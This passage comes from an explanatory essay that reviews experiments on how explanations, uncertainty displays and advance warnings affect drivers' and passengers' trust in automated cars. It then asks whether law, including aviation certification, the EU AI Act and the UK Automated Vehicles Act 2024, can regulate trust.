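| Explanations with feedback | 24 | 0.30 standard deviations better |

The first figure is clearly below zero, but the second could plausibly be anything from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from experience how reliable the AI is. A person who sees a highlighted phrase and then learns that the answer was wrong can start to recognise which highlights to doubt.

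No study in their analysis gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so feedback may not have caused the difference. Bansal and colleagues' experiment also gives some reason for caution, because it told every participant after each answer whether it was right, yet explanations helped no more than a confidence score alone. With either one, people working with the AI did better than the AI or people alone. Feedback may have helped participants learn when to believe the score, so that explanations added little.

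Drivers see how the car performs only while they rely on it, so a needless takeover looks to them like a necessary one. A manufacturer could correct this by replaying a driver's takeovers in simulation and sending her the results after the journey. If she learned that the car would have coped without her in nine cases out of ten, and which warning had come before the tenth, she could begin to tell which of the car's warnings called for a takeover.

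## What driving experiments with explanations found

Few experiments on explanations in cars have given drivers this kind of feedback. Most researchers have asked people how much they trusted the car, and some have also recorded how people drove or took over control.

The results are easy to misread because the participants' role depended on the level of automation. At Levels 2 and 3 they were operators who might have to intervene, so an explanation could make their driving safer or more dangerous. At Level 4 they were passengers, even when they sat behind the steering wheel, so an explanation could affect their comfort but not their safety.

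### What the car is doing, and why

In 2015, Koo and colleagues compared messages that told drivers what the car was doing, for example braking, with messages that told them why, for example because of an obstacle ahead. Some drivers received both and some received neither. The messages came before the car acted. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) summarises the results. Drivers who received only the reason felt most positive about the car. Those who received both messages drove most safely, but felt less positive than those who received neither. Those who learned only what the car was doing drove least safely.

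A manufacturer that chose its messages by customer satisfaction would therefore give only the reason for the car's action, which would make driving somewhat less safe. It is unclear why describing the action without giving a reason made people drive worse. Drivers can already feel the car braking, so the message may have taken up their attention without telling them where to look. Koo and colleagues measured driving, feelings and acceptance, so their experiment provides evidence about safety but no direct evidence about calibrated trust.

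Explanations can also teach people to drive. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) describes an experiment, which Kaufman published with two colleagues in 2024, in which an AI coach taught people to drive a racing car in a full-motion simulator. The coach explained what to do, why, or both, and people heard or saw the explanations, for example as a racing line projected onto the track. The researchers compared each person's driving before and after the coaching. Explaining what to do and explaining why each helped people learn, but too much information could overwhelm them.

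Unlike a racing student, who can practise the same corner again, an operator often gets only one chance to apply what she knows. Still, a car that coached its driver on ordinary journeys might slow the loss of manual skill that Bainbridge described. The experiment also measured confidence and trust, but did not test whether people relied on an automated car at the right times.

### Before or after the car acts

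Du and colleagues ran their own experiment on when an explanation should come. Thirty-two people, with an average age of 27, sat in a real Nissan surrounded by projected road scenes. The simulated car worked at Level 4, so nobody had to take over. Each person took four drives of six to eight minutes:

- The car gave no explanations.
- A voice explained each unexpected manoeuvre seven seconds beforehand, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."
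- The voice explained each manoeuvre within a second afterwards.
- The voice explained what was coming and then asked for permission to do it.

People gave the car higher trust ratings when it explained its actions in advance than in any other drive, and each difference was statistically significant. But the average trust rating across the drives with advance and late explanations was not significantly higher than the rating with no explanations. The researchers concluded that an explanation has to come before the action to increase trust.

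Neither anxiety nor mental workload differed significantly between the drives. Du and colleagues calculated a 92 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so they could still have missed a small one. Anxiety averaged 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and workload 3.5 out of 20, so there was also little of either to reduce. In a 2016 experiment by Koo and colleagues, advance warnings did reduce anxiety. Their participants still did part of the driving, and Du and colleagues suggest that such drivers find it more unsettling when the car acts without a stated reason.

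Having the car ask for permission brought little benefit. When people ranked the four drives by trust, they put the drive with permission requests about level with the one that had advance explanations. But they gave it lower trust ratings on the questionnaire and thought the car was less intelligent.

Each drive contained different events, which weakens the evidence on timing. A vehicle swerved ahead of the car in the drive without explanations, and a truck stopped abruptly in the drive with late explanations. In the drive with advance explanations, the car met an oversized vehicle, heavy traffic and an approaching police car. People may have trusted the car more in that drive partly because the events were less alarming.

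Earlier studies fit the same pattern, though they differed in more than timing. Du and colleagues report that Forster and others (2017) found higher trust when a voice announced what the car was about to do. Körber and others (2018) explained a takeover request after the driver had received it, and trust did not rise significantly. Their drivers did feel they understood the system better, which could help an operator recognise similar situations later even if it doesn't increase her trust in the car.

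Du and colleagues measured only the level of trust. Their car acted reasonably in every event, so the experiment can't show whether advance explanations would also have raised trust in a car that was making a mistake.

### Preparing drivers for a malfunction

A manufacturer can also tell drivers before a trip what might make the system fail. Kraus and colleagues tested this in the second of two simulator experiments with a Level 3 car on a motorway. Participants played a game on a tablet while the car drove, and repeatedly rated their trust from 1 to 7. For some participants, the car malfunctioned partway through the drive, gave a warning, slowed down and stopped at the side of the road.

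Before the drive, about half of the 47 participants in this experiment learned that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the car's sensors. They also practised with a malfunction and the stop that followed. The rest learned only that the car would switch to a safe mode if something went wrong. In the earlier experiment, all 31 participants had practised with a malfunction, but none had learned its cause.

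| Participants whose car malfunctioned | Trust before | Trust just after | Trust after more driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: practice, no cause (16 people) | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second experiment: neither practice nor cause (11 people) | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second experiment: practice and cause (12 people) | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell and then recovered in the groups that did not know the cause, but hardly changed in the group that did. Learning about the car's weakness did not significantly lower trust at the start of the drive, which might reassure a company that fears losing customers by admitting faults.

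The second experiment can't separate the effect of knowing the cause from that of practice, because the same people had both. Trust still fell in the first experiment, which suggests that practice alone was not enough to prevent the dip. But the groups were small and came from different experiments. Kraus and colleagues also tested each group's dip separately, and found a significant dip in one group and no significant dip in the other. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two dips.

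Trust that stays steady after a malfunction can be well calibrated. A driver who already expects reflections to stop the car occasionally learns little when it happens, so she has no strong reason to trust the car less. But the researchers recorded trust ratings but not reliance, and the malfunction ended in a controlled stop that required no quick reaction. The ratings don't show whether the informed drivers would have watched more carefully when approaching a white truck.

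The first experiment also qualifies the finding that trust soon recovers after a takeover request. Trust recovered after the first request, but not after another near the end of the drive. Among people whose car never malfunctioned, average trust fell from 5.72 to 5.12 after the later request, and was 5.02 at the final rating. Trust might have recovered on a longer drive, but repeated requests could also do lasting damage, which would matter to a driver whose commute crosses the system's limits every day.

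### Showing how sure the car is

Drivers given advance information know which conditions to look out for, but they still have to notice them. An uncertainty display continuously shows the car's confidence level. In 2013, Helldin and colleagues showed drivers this level as seven bars in the instrument cluster. Drivers who saw the bars took over faster than those who didn't, and could also spend longer on other tasks.

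Calibrated reliance should produce this pattern, in which drivers monitor less while the car is working well and respond faster when it isn't. But, as with the roadworks warning in the earlier calculation, looking away is safe only if the display rarely misses a problem.

In *Improving the Driver–Automation Interaction*, another simulator experiment from 2013, Beller and colleagues used a symbol to show uncertainty. Each participant drove with a more reliable and a less reliable version of the automation. When the automation failed, drivers who had seen the symbol had a longer time to collision, which is the time left before impact if nobody changes speed or direction. They also knew more about the system's fallibility, yet they trusted it more than other drivers did.

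A car that signals its uncertainty can therefore gain trust, perhaps because drivers believe it more when it signals none. Beller and colleagues came closer to testing calibration than most researchers have, because they varied the car's reliability. But higher overall trust doesn't show that calibration improved. If the uncertainty symbol improved calibration, drivers' trust in the reliable and unreliable versions should also have differed more with the symbol than without it.

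In *Automation transparency*, Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues (2018) measured a wider range of effects in a simulator, including trust, monitoring, workload and takeovers. Their uncertainty display helped drivers calibrate their trust and take over more safely. Drivers also adjusted where they looked according to how uncertain the car was, which is good evidence that they were using the display. But the display increased their workload and interfered with their other tasks.

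That drawback seems to conflict with Helldin's result, in which drivers could spend longer on other tasks. Both could be true if drivers feel able to look away but the display keeps drawing their eyes back. The same researchers later displayed the uncertainty of several driving functions separately. Less experienced drivers benefited most, and interviews suggested that the added workload was a major obstacle to these benefits.

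Kunze and colleagues' finding also bears on where to put a warning. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's software repeatedly reclassified the pedestrian, a sign of uncertainty that it could have reported several seconds before impact. A safety driver looking at a phone would probably have missed a symbol in the instrument cluster. She might have noticed a sound, but she would have taken it seriously only if it had been rare on other trips.

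### Wrong explanations of good driving

The messages in all these experiments were meant to be accurate. In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when they are wrong. In an online experiment, 232 people (average age 24) watched 10- to 30-second videos of simulated driving. Each person saw nine situations three times, with a different message each time. The car drove identically in all three versions, and the researchers analysed only situations in which it drove correctly.

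For example, when the car braked for a pedestrian, the accurate message mentioned both the braking and the pedestrian. Another version gave the right action but named a cyclist as the reason. The worst version described the car as merging right because of a cyclist.

| Response | Accurate message | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car, out of 10 | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
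| Confidence in its driving ability, out of 10 | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation, out of 10 | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 36.5% | 24.3% | 16.0% |

Kaufman and colleagues expected people to dislike wrong explanations, but were surprised that people also thought less of the driving. That reaction may have been sensible, because a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may misjudge how fast the person will move, even if it brakes correctly this time. If the explanation accurately reflects what the car detected, it reveals a fault in detection, and confidence should fall. But if a separate model wrote the explanation, the mistake may have nothing to do with the driving.

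The participants could not tell whether the explanations came from a separate model or faithfully described how the car made its decisions. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that designers could provide separate indicators for the explanations and the driving, so that people don't judge one by the other. That would help if the explanations came from a separate model, but if they were faithful, it would teach people to ignore a useful warning that the driving may also be wrong.

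When the message described the wrong action, people lost more confidence if that action would have caused a crash. This makes sense for an operator, who might grab the wheel on hearing that the car is about to turn into traffic, and cause an accident that the car's driving would have avoided. Participants in this experiment, however, had no steering wheel.

People were also less willing to rely on the car when they saw a greater risk of harm, but more willing when the driving seemed difficult, perhaps because they doubted they could do better themselves. A wrong reason reduced comfort more in difficult situations and less in those with a greater risk of harm. When the message was wrong about both the action and the reason, neither difficulty nor risk of harm clearly changed how much comfort people lost.

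These mistakes did not measurably change people's general trust in automated vehicles, although people felt they understood such vehicles less well afterwards. Their loss of confidence was therefore fairly specific to the videos with the mistakes.

The effects may be smaller in a real car. The participants saw right and wrong versions of the same situation, which made the mistakes conspicuous. They also watched for only a few seconds and had nothing else to do. Every version had a message, so the experiment can't show whether a wrong explanation is worse than none.

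### Spoken explanations for passengers

Passengers can also get more explanations than they want. In *When2Talk*, Hamid, Li and Liang (2026) put 41 people in the front passenger seat of a Level 4 car simulated in a virtual-reality headset. At different times they watched the road, did a phone task with regular breaks, or watched a video on the phone.

In one half of the session, a recorded voice described every event as soon as it happened. In the other half, it announced an emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and did not mention three other events. One of these was a pedestrian crossing in front of a passenger who was already watching the road.

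| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Voice describes every event | Voice is selective |
|---|---|---|
| How much it interrupted | 3.71 | 2.14 |
| How appropriate it was | 4.50 | 5.09 |
| How useful it was | 4.51 | 3.71 |
| Trust in its decision to speak or stay silent | 4.95 | 4.96 |

The trust rating concerned the voice's decisions, not the car's driving. After each half, people also answered three broader questions about confidence, reliability and trustworthiness. The average score on these questions was 4.66 when the voice described everything and 5.08 when it was selective, not a significant difference. With 41 people, the true difference could have been anything from 0.2 points in favour of constant speech to about one point in favour of selective speech.

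Passengers also disagreed about the voices, which the averages don't show. The more someone trusted automated vehicles before the experiment, the more appropriate they found the selective voice compared with the constant one (r = 0.79). In written answers, some participants wanted confirmation that the car had noticed things. One complained that silence "removes useful evidence that the system detected the event." This passenger was using the messages to check the car, much as an operator would, although a passenger who finds a mistake can do little about it.

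Ratings of one message can also depend on the messages around it. The announcement about the emergency vehicle had the same wording and timing in both halves, yet people found it slightly more interrupting when the voice was otherwise selective (2.46 compared with 1.90). Testing a message in isolation might therefore poorly predict how passengers will respond to it during a whole ride.

Hamid and colleagues recorded all their messages in advance. Language models can instead write explanations during the ride and answer passengers' questions. *What's Happening* (2025) reports that a system of this kind increased trust by more than 30 per cent in ordinary environments. But a percentage change in a trust rating depends on how the researchers number the scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a rise from 3 to 3.9 is 30 per cent. If they numbered the same answers from 0 to 6, the rise would be from 2 to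 2.9, or 45 per cent.

Participants in the experiment in *Vision-Integrated LLMs for Autonomous Driving Assistance* (2025) analysed driving scenarios before seeing a language model's answers to them. They completed Körber's trust scale at the start and end of the experiment. Answering first lets people compare the model's answers with their own. But a change in their trust would show calibration only if the researchers also compared it with the quality of the model's answers.

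### From the simulator to the road

The table lists the experiments most directly relevant to operators or passengers. Its last column separates evidence that people relied on the car appropriately from evidence only that their trust in it rose or fell.

| Experiment | Participant's role | What the researchers varied | Main result | Evidence of calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koo and colleagues (2015) | Operator | Messages about the action, the reason, both or neither | Safest driving with both, least safe with the action alone | None; measured driving |
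| Helldin and colleagues | Operator | Uncertainty bars | Faster takeovers and more time for other tasks | Indirect, from behaviour |
| Beller and colleagues | Operator | Uncertainty symbol and the car's reliability | More time to collision after a failure, and higher trust | Indirect, from behaviour |
| Kunze and colleagues | Operator | Uncertainty display | Safer takeovers but higher workload | Some; gaze followed the uncertainty |
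| Kraus and colleagues | Operator | Advance information about malfunctions | No significant dip in trust after a malfunction | None; measured trust only |
| Kaufman | Learner driver | Content and form of coaching | Information about what and why both helped | None; measured learning |
| Du and colleagues | Passenger in the driver's seat | Timing of explanations, and asking permission | Highest trust with advance explanations | None; measured trust only |
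| Kaufman and colleagues | Viewer of videos | Accuracy of explanations | Mistakes lowered confidence in unchanged driving | None; the car always drove well |
| Hamid and colleagues | Passenger | Constant or selective speech | Less interruption, no clear change in trust | None; measured opinions |

Uncertainty displays have the best evidence of helping operators. Three research groups found, in behaviour as well as ratings, that drivers with these displays responded better when they needed to take over. Koo's results suggest that operators also benefit from learning what the car is about to do and why. The experiments on advance information are encouraging, but researchers still need to test whether informed drivers take over at the right times.

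The passenger experiments mostly concern whether people will enjoy the ride and use the service again. A robotaxi company can reasonably use them to design its voice messages. A company that sells Level 2 cars should not cite them as evidence of safety, because its customers have to watch the road, and a reassuring message might make them watch it less. In their review of the field, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, Tekkesinoglu, Habibovic and Kunze (2025) concluded that it was still unclear how explanations should adapt to different levels of automation.

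Some of these findings probably apply to real roads better than others. A display that takes effort to read in a simulator is likely to take at least as much in traffic. The benefits are less certain, because a driver has to keep noticing the display after months in which it was seldom important. Unexpected events came only one or two minutes apart in Du and colleagues' drives, which gave participants much more reason to listen than a driver has when the car needs help once a month.

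Most experiments also lasted about an hour and used young adults. Jansen, Colley and colleagues ran theirs over three days. Every morning and evening, 50 people watched videos of real driving, with graphics that showed the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and vehicles. Real footage makes the scenes more lifelike, but viewers still can't take over or get hurt.

Takeovers also depend on several factors together. Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, in *Investigating factors influencing takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, point out that researchers often study traffic, drivers' other tasks and message design separately. A display that works for someone playing a game on an empty motorway might fail for someone on a video call in heavy traffic, even if neither the call nor the traffic seemed to cause problems when tested alone.

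None of the experiments in the table took place in a moving car on a public road. Robotaxi companies could test explanations there fairly easily by giving different messages to randomly chosen passengers and recording complaints, requests to stop and repeat bookings. According to Kaufman and colleagues, Waymo and Tesla vehicles already have explanation displays.

A robotaxi trial would not show how explanations affect operators' reliance, because passengers never take over. To test whether drivers can use an explanation in time, researchers would need to stage failures for Level 2 and Level 3 drivers on a closed track, where the car would hit a foam barrier if the driver failed to take over. They would also need to record how often owners look at the display after months of ordinary use, to learn whether owners still pay attention to the explanations.

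## Whether trust can be regulated

A government could require manufacturers to run such tests before they sell a car, but it could not order drivers to trust the car afterwards. A sceptic can turn this into an argument that law cannot regulate trust at all:

1. Law can command conduct but not attitudes.
2. Trust is an attitude.
3. Therefore law cannot regulate trust.

Premise 2 follows from Lee and See's definition. A law against letting go of the wheel, for example, regulates reliance rather than trust, because drivers could obey it without changing their opinion of the car. Someone who defines trust as behaviour would reject the premise, and might say that such a law regulates trust directly.

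Premise 1 is mostly right. Courts consider attitudes, for example when they ask whether a killer meant to kill, but they don't punish the intention alone. Trust is especially hard to command because it usually depends on evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable to will themselves to trust someone without any evidence that the person is trustworthy. Some philosophers think people can sometimes decide to trust, as when a father trusts his son in the hope of making him more responsible. That reason doesn't apply to a car, because its owner's trust doesn't improve how it drives.

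However, the sceptic's conclusion follows only if regulating something means commanding it. A government can't order people to be healthy, but it can stop a company from polluting their drinking water. Similarly, it can regulate the things that affect people's trust in a system: how well the system works, what evidence people have about it, what its makers claim about it, and the conditions in which people use it.

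Regulation can probably influence some of the factors that affect trust more easily than others. *Regulating for Trust* (2023) analyses 16 such factors for AI and automation, and how far regulation can influence each. Rules about which tasks AI may do are more likely to affect trust than measures that make people aware of complacency and automation bias.

### What aviation law can and cannot do

Commercial aviation has used all four parts of this route for decades.

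| What trust responds to | Example from aviation | Who learns from it or depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| The system's trustworthiness | A regulator certifies an aircraft's design before it carries passengers | Everyone on board |
| Evidence about the system | Public investigators examine accidents and publish their findings | Airlines, regulators and, through the news, passengers |
| Claims made for it | The regulator approves a flight manual that states the aircraft's limits | Pilots |
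| Conditions of use | Airline pilots must train on the particular type of aircraft | Pilots and passengers |

These protections can fail, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had added software that could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US regulator had certified the design, and Boeing had left the software out of the pilots' manual. Pilots who trusted the aircraft had some justification, but their trust was not well-grounded.

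Evidence from the accidents then showed what certification had missed. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft, but only after the second crash. The US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software and the training. Aviation law therefore allows regulators to correct mistakes in certification.

It is harder to show that the law produces public confidence. Many people fly, but they have also seen accidents become rarer and have few other ways to cross an ocean. Regulation probably supports their confidence mainly by making flying safer. Nobody can compare today's passengers with those of an unregulated industry with the same safety record, so aviation doesn't show that people trust aircraft because a regulator has certified them.

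The comparison with airlines also suits a robotaxi better than a Level 2 car. Airline and robotaxi passengers have no task to neglect if they trust the vehicle too much, but a Level 2 driver who does so may stop watching the road. Airlines deal with overtrust among pilots through training and regular checks, which private drivers do not get.

### Trustworthiness before trust

Even if regulation could raise trust, that might be the wrong aim. In a 2009 lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill argued that trust cannot be obtained directly because the other party gives or withholds it. Trust benefits those who give it only if it is well placed. Investors trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with billions, while some parents distrusted the MMR vaccine and left their children at risk of measles. More trust would have helped the parents but not the investors. In *Behavioral Law & Policy of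 AI Trust*, the legal scholar Lobel (2023) likewise wants policy to aim for the right amount and kind of trust in AI.

O'Neill thinks that systems of accountability, such as audits, should give institutions a reason to behave well and give non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. A system can succeed at the first and fail at the second. For example, trustworthy doctors may still have to give patients consent forms that the patients cannot understand. Simplified information can also mislead, because a school league table is easy to read but may treat marks in very different subjects as equivalent.

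A safety rating for a car's automation could be misleading in the same way if it averaged over every kind of road. A sentence explaining that the cruise control would not slow for stopped vehicles at motorway speeds could have been more useful to the driver in San Antonio. It would have made the driver's trust more specific without increasing it.

O'Neill also observed that polls generally showed trust declining over the 20 or 30 years in which governments strengthened accountability. She accepted that malpractice explained some cases of distrust, but asked whether stronger accountability was the wrong remedy. Scandals could have caused both the new rules and the distrust, so the decline doesn't prove that accountability reduces trust.

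Greater openness can fail to reassure people. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2023) cites O'Neill's example of annual reports to the UK Parliament on animal experiments. The reports seem only to have increased distrust of scientists and drug companies. But if people had good reason to dislike what they learned from the reports, lower trust may have been the right response.

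### Regulation as a reason to trust

O'Neill argues that regulation helps people judge whether someone deserves trust. Research on institution-based trust treats regulation itself as a reason to trust. *What is Trust?* (McKnight and Chervany, 2000) offered a model of trust that drew on several disciplines. According to Laux and colleagues, McKnight and Chervany also argued that people in modern societies can trust strangers because licensing, auditing and law enforcement deter harm or punish those who do it.

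Kosonen, Blomqvist and Ellonen (2008), in *Trust and its Impersonal Nature*, use two terms from earlier work by McKnight and others. "Structural assurance" is the security people feel because of guarantees and safety nets. "Situational normality" is the belief that things are customary and in proper order. For example, a visitor to a city might get into a robotaxi run by a company she has never heard of because the city licenses the service and an insurer would pay for any injury, which is structural assurance. Seeing everyone else use the cars may also make the ride seem normal to her, which is situational normality.

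This answers the sceptic better than showing that regulation can make cars safer. The visitor trusts the car partly because of the law, although she knows nothing about how it drives. But a licence is better evidence than insurance, because it may show that someone tested the car, while insurance reduces the cost of a crash to her but not its likelihood. The appearance of normality is even worse evidence when failures are silent, as on the *Royal Majesty*, where everything seemed in order for more than 33 hours.

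A licence also gives her little reason to trust the car if she distrusts the authority that issued it. Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) argues that regulators must earn public trust too. The research Laux and colleagues reviewed leaves unclear whether people accept a technology's risks because they trust the institutions that manage those risks, or trust the institutions because they already like the technology. If the second explanation is right, a new regulator will do little to win over people who dislike automated cars.

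### Control as a substitute for trust

In debates about weapons, governments have mostly asked for control instead of trust. McFarland found in *Reconciling trust and control in the military use of artificial intelligence* that the idea of trusting a system to behave as desired was almost absent from regulatory discussions, although developers often say they are aiming for trust. An international group of government experts has discussed limiting where and for how long an autonomous weapon may operate, training its operators, and providing ways for a person to switch it off.

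McFarland describes two views from research on organisations. One is that control and trust are substitutes, so a manager who trusts an employee less supervises them more. The other is that control and trust can reinforce each other. He warns that this research was about relationships between people and should be applied to machines only cautiously.

Both views could be true of the same device. Suppose the law requires a delivery robot to have a limiter that keeps it at walking pace. The robot's remote supervisor no longer has to trust it to choose a safe speed, so control has replaced trust. The limiter also makes it safer for her to let the robot steer, and if it steers well, her trust in its steering may grow.

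McFarland suggests that law should set limits without interfering too much in how people meet them. Designers would then make sure that operators never needed to trust a system beyond those limits. This works best for limits that a machine can enforce, such as a maximum speed or a permitted area, and less well when control depends on a person. The safety driver in Tempe had a working brake pedal but did not use it in time. An operator overrides a car only if she is watching and doubts it at the right moment, so legally requiring an override does not remove the need for calibrated trust.

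Some people also hope that human control will produce trust. *Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022; a different O'Neill), published by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes "meaningful human control" as the traditional way to build confidence in military AI. But people may feel as confident about an override that nobody could use in time as about one that works.

### Acceptable risk in EU law

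The European Union's law on AI uses the word "trustworthy". Laux and colleagues argue that the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act conflated trustworthiness with acceptable risk. The proposal banned AI practices whose risks it classed as unacceptable, and allowed high-risk systems onto the market if their remaining risks were judged "acceptable", often by the developers themselves.

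Laux and colleagues make two main objections. First, ordinary citizens may see a risk very differently from the experts who accept it, and developers have a commercial interest in whether it is judged acceptable. Second, the proposal treated trustworthiness as something a product either has or lacks when it goes on sale. They think developers and institutions have to establish trustworthiness continually, through checks, communication and accountability.

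Regulators have to decide how much risk is acceptable. When they certify large aircraft, for example, they aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. But approval is usually a yes or a no, while a system's trustworthiness is a matter of degree and depends on the conditions.

The motorway car from the earlier example shows how a single approval can hide a higher failure rate in some conditions. If a regulator accepted any car that failed on fewer than 1 per cent of stretches, this car would pass with its average of 0.59 per cent, even though it fails on 5 per cent of stretches with roadworks. The approval would be correct by the regulator's standard, but a driver who took it as permission to look away in roadworks would be overtrusting the car.

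Laux and colleagues were criticising the proposed Act, and their review covered AI in public services, which citizens often cannot refuse to use. The Act the EU later adopted still requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk to a level "judged to be acceptable". *Beyond trustworthy AI* notes that the Act is meant to promote the uptake of trustworthy AI but sets no explicit goal for human trust. By O'Neill's standard, that omission could be a strength, since the law would make systems more trustworthy and leave people to decide whether to trust them. Promoting uptake is harder to defend on her view, because a government that wants people to use more AI has a reason to raise their trust whether or not it is warranted.

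### Systems that change after approval

Even a careful approval of an AI system can go out of date because, as Middleton, Letouzé and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trust, Regulation and Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence within the European Region*, the system's behaviour can change after its release. They claim that since the Industrial Revolution trust has ultimately rested in regulatory systems, but that people must now trust machines to regulate themselves within boundaries. They attribute this shift to research on how people interact with autonomous machines, but cite no study that demonstrates it.

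Middleton and colleagues are right that learning systems make approval harder, but that doesn't mean the machine takes over the regulator's role. A car's software usually changes because its manufacturer sends an update, and a regulator can require the manufacturer to test it first. Aviation regulators already require approval for changes to an aircraft's design. If a car adjusted its own driving from day to day, someone would still have to set limits and check that the car stayed within them. Middleton and colleagues themselves call assurance a pathway to trust, and list the continuous assurance of adaptive systems as a research challenge.

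Their clearest case of a shift comes from a British general, who said that even the best human operator could not defend against machines making thousands of manoeuvres a second. They expect commanders to trust AI "as a matter of necessity" unless a treaty prevents it. But necessity is a better explanation for relying on AI than for trusting it, as it was for the tired driver.

### Do people trust regulated systems more?

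Wanting a system to be regulated is different from trusting it because it is regulated. Someone who tells a pollster that robotaxis need strict rules may distrust them so much that no rule would change her mind, or she may want the rules because they would make her feel safe. Her answer alone doesn't show how regulation would affect her trust.

The wording of survey questions makes this harder. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll that O'Neill cites, 90 per cent of people in the UK said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18 per cent said the same of journalists. She objects that such questions concern whole professions, while people have to judge particular doctors and journalists. Laux and colleagues criticise the survey item "I trust the AI science community to do what is right" for the same reason. Agreeing with it would not show whether someone trusted a particular system.

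People's actions may also differ from what they tell pollsters. In the Times Higher Education interview *Onora O’Neill*, O’Neill points out that people may say they don't trust hospital consultants but still want operations and are cross about delays.

Experiments can do more than polls to separate these possibilities, but few have tested regulation itself. Laux and colleagues searched two research databases in April 2022 and found 541 papers on trust and AI in the public sector. Only nine were empirical studies that fitted all their criteria, including that they treated citizens' trust as an outcome. None had participants from the EU. The findings therefore bear only indirectly on automated cars or on the AI Act:

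| Study | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aoki, Japan | Telling people that a human remained involved in AI-assisted care planning | More people trusted the AI-assisted plan over one made without AI |
| Aoki, Japan | Telling people why the government was introducing chatbots | Reasons that benefited citizens raised trust, but only slightly |
| Kennedy and colleagues | Features of algorithms that advise on public policy | Transparency had no strong effect on trust |
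| Yalcin and colleagues, United States | Human or algorithmic judges | People trusted algorithmic judges less and were less willing to take a case to them |
| Wang and colleagues, China | Use of a tax-advice robot | No significant relationship with trust in government |

The result on care planning is the most relevant, because a law can require a human to remain involved. But the study did not compare plans that a person checked because the law required it with plans that a person checked voluntarily. The result is therefore evidence that people value human involvement, but not that they trust a system more because it is regulated.

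A survey of Americans by Zhang and Dafoe also shows why the two questions need separate answers. Respondents had only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and other institutions to develop and manage AI in the public interest, but their level of trust did not predict whether they supported developing AI. The survey took place soon after the 2018 Facebook and Cambridge Analytica scandal, so distrust of technology companies may have been unusually high.

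To find out whether regulation affects trust in self-driving cars, researchers could show each participant a car that drives either well or badly, and tell half of them that a regulator has approved it. Suppose that participants who aren't told this rate their trust at an average of 4.6 out of 7 for the good car and 3.1 for the bad one, while those who are told give averages of 5.3 and 4.4. Approval would have raised trust in both cars but made it less responsive to how well they drive, because the gap between the ratings would have shrunk from 1.5 points to 0.9.

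### How an approval label can produce overtrust

An approval label is useful when people can't test a product themselves, but its value depends on a process they don't see. In the EU, high-risk AI systems carry the CE marking to show that they conform to the AI Act. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* describes the marking as a heuristic, a shortcut that buyers can use instead of investigating a system themselves.

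Suppose 80 per cent of the car models that manufacturers submit are safe enough. A strict regulator approves 95 per cent of those and 20 per cent of the rest, so 5 per cent of the models it approves are not safe enough. If a lax regulator approves the same share of safe models but 80 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to about 17 per cent. Buyers would see the same label under either regulator, even though 17 per cent is hardly better than the 20 per cent among all submitted models.

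Under the 2021 proposal, developers could pay an outside body, apparently of their choice, to assess a system. Laux and colleagues warn that such bodies might favour developers to win repeat business. They also warn that trust can be "gameable", since assuring people that a human is in the loop may raise their trust even if that human has little or no effect on the decision.

Even honest approval of a safer car can make an operator worse off if it leads her to monitor less. The operator who monitored the motorway car only in roadworks had an expected cost of 1.1 per stretch. Suppose a regulator approves the car after making the manufacturer halve its failure rate on every kind of road. If the approval persuades her to stop monitoring, her expected cost rises to 2.95. The car would have to be more than five times as safe as the original for her to do better without monitoring than she did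 at first. An operator who never monitored would see her expected cost fall from 5.9 to 2.95, so the overall effect depends on how many operators stop monitoring because of the approval.

Labels may also have no effect. Michigan State University's list of D. Harrison McKnight's publications includes a 2004 paper on initial trust whose title refers to "the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals". A seal that nobody notices won't help anyone choose a better product, though it won't cause overtrust either.

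A regulator could reduce the danger by approving a car for particular conditions, just as a flight manual states an aircraft's limits. "Approved for hands-free use on motorways, except in roadworks" is more useful to a driver than a general mark of quality. The driver still has to recognise the roadworks in time, so the regulator would also need to check that the car can warn her about them.

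## Rules on marketing, driver monitoring and information

Drivers may never read the conditions on a car's approval, but they will probably see its advertisements. If the advertisements suggest that the car drives itself, drivers may look away on roads where the regulator expected them to watch. Governments have therefore made rules about what companies may claim, how cars must keep drivers attentive and what information users should get. After a crash, a court may also decide how much the manufacturer must pay.

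### What companies may call a car

The UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* creates two offences covering the marketing of vehicles that the government has not authorised as automated. Section 78 forbids businesses to use certain terms when they promote or sell such a vehicle to people who might use it in Great Britain. Section 79 forbids marketing that is likely to confuse those people about whether the vehicle can travel "autonomously, safely and legally". Either offence is punishable by up to two years in prison, and directors are also guilty if they consented to it or it resulted from their neglect.

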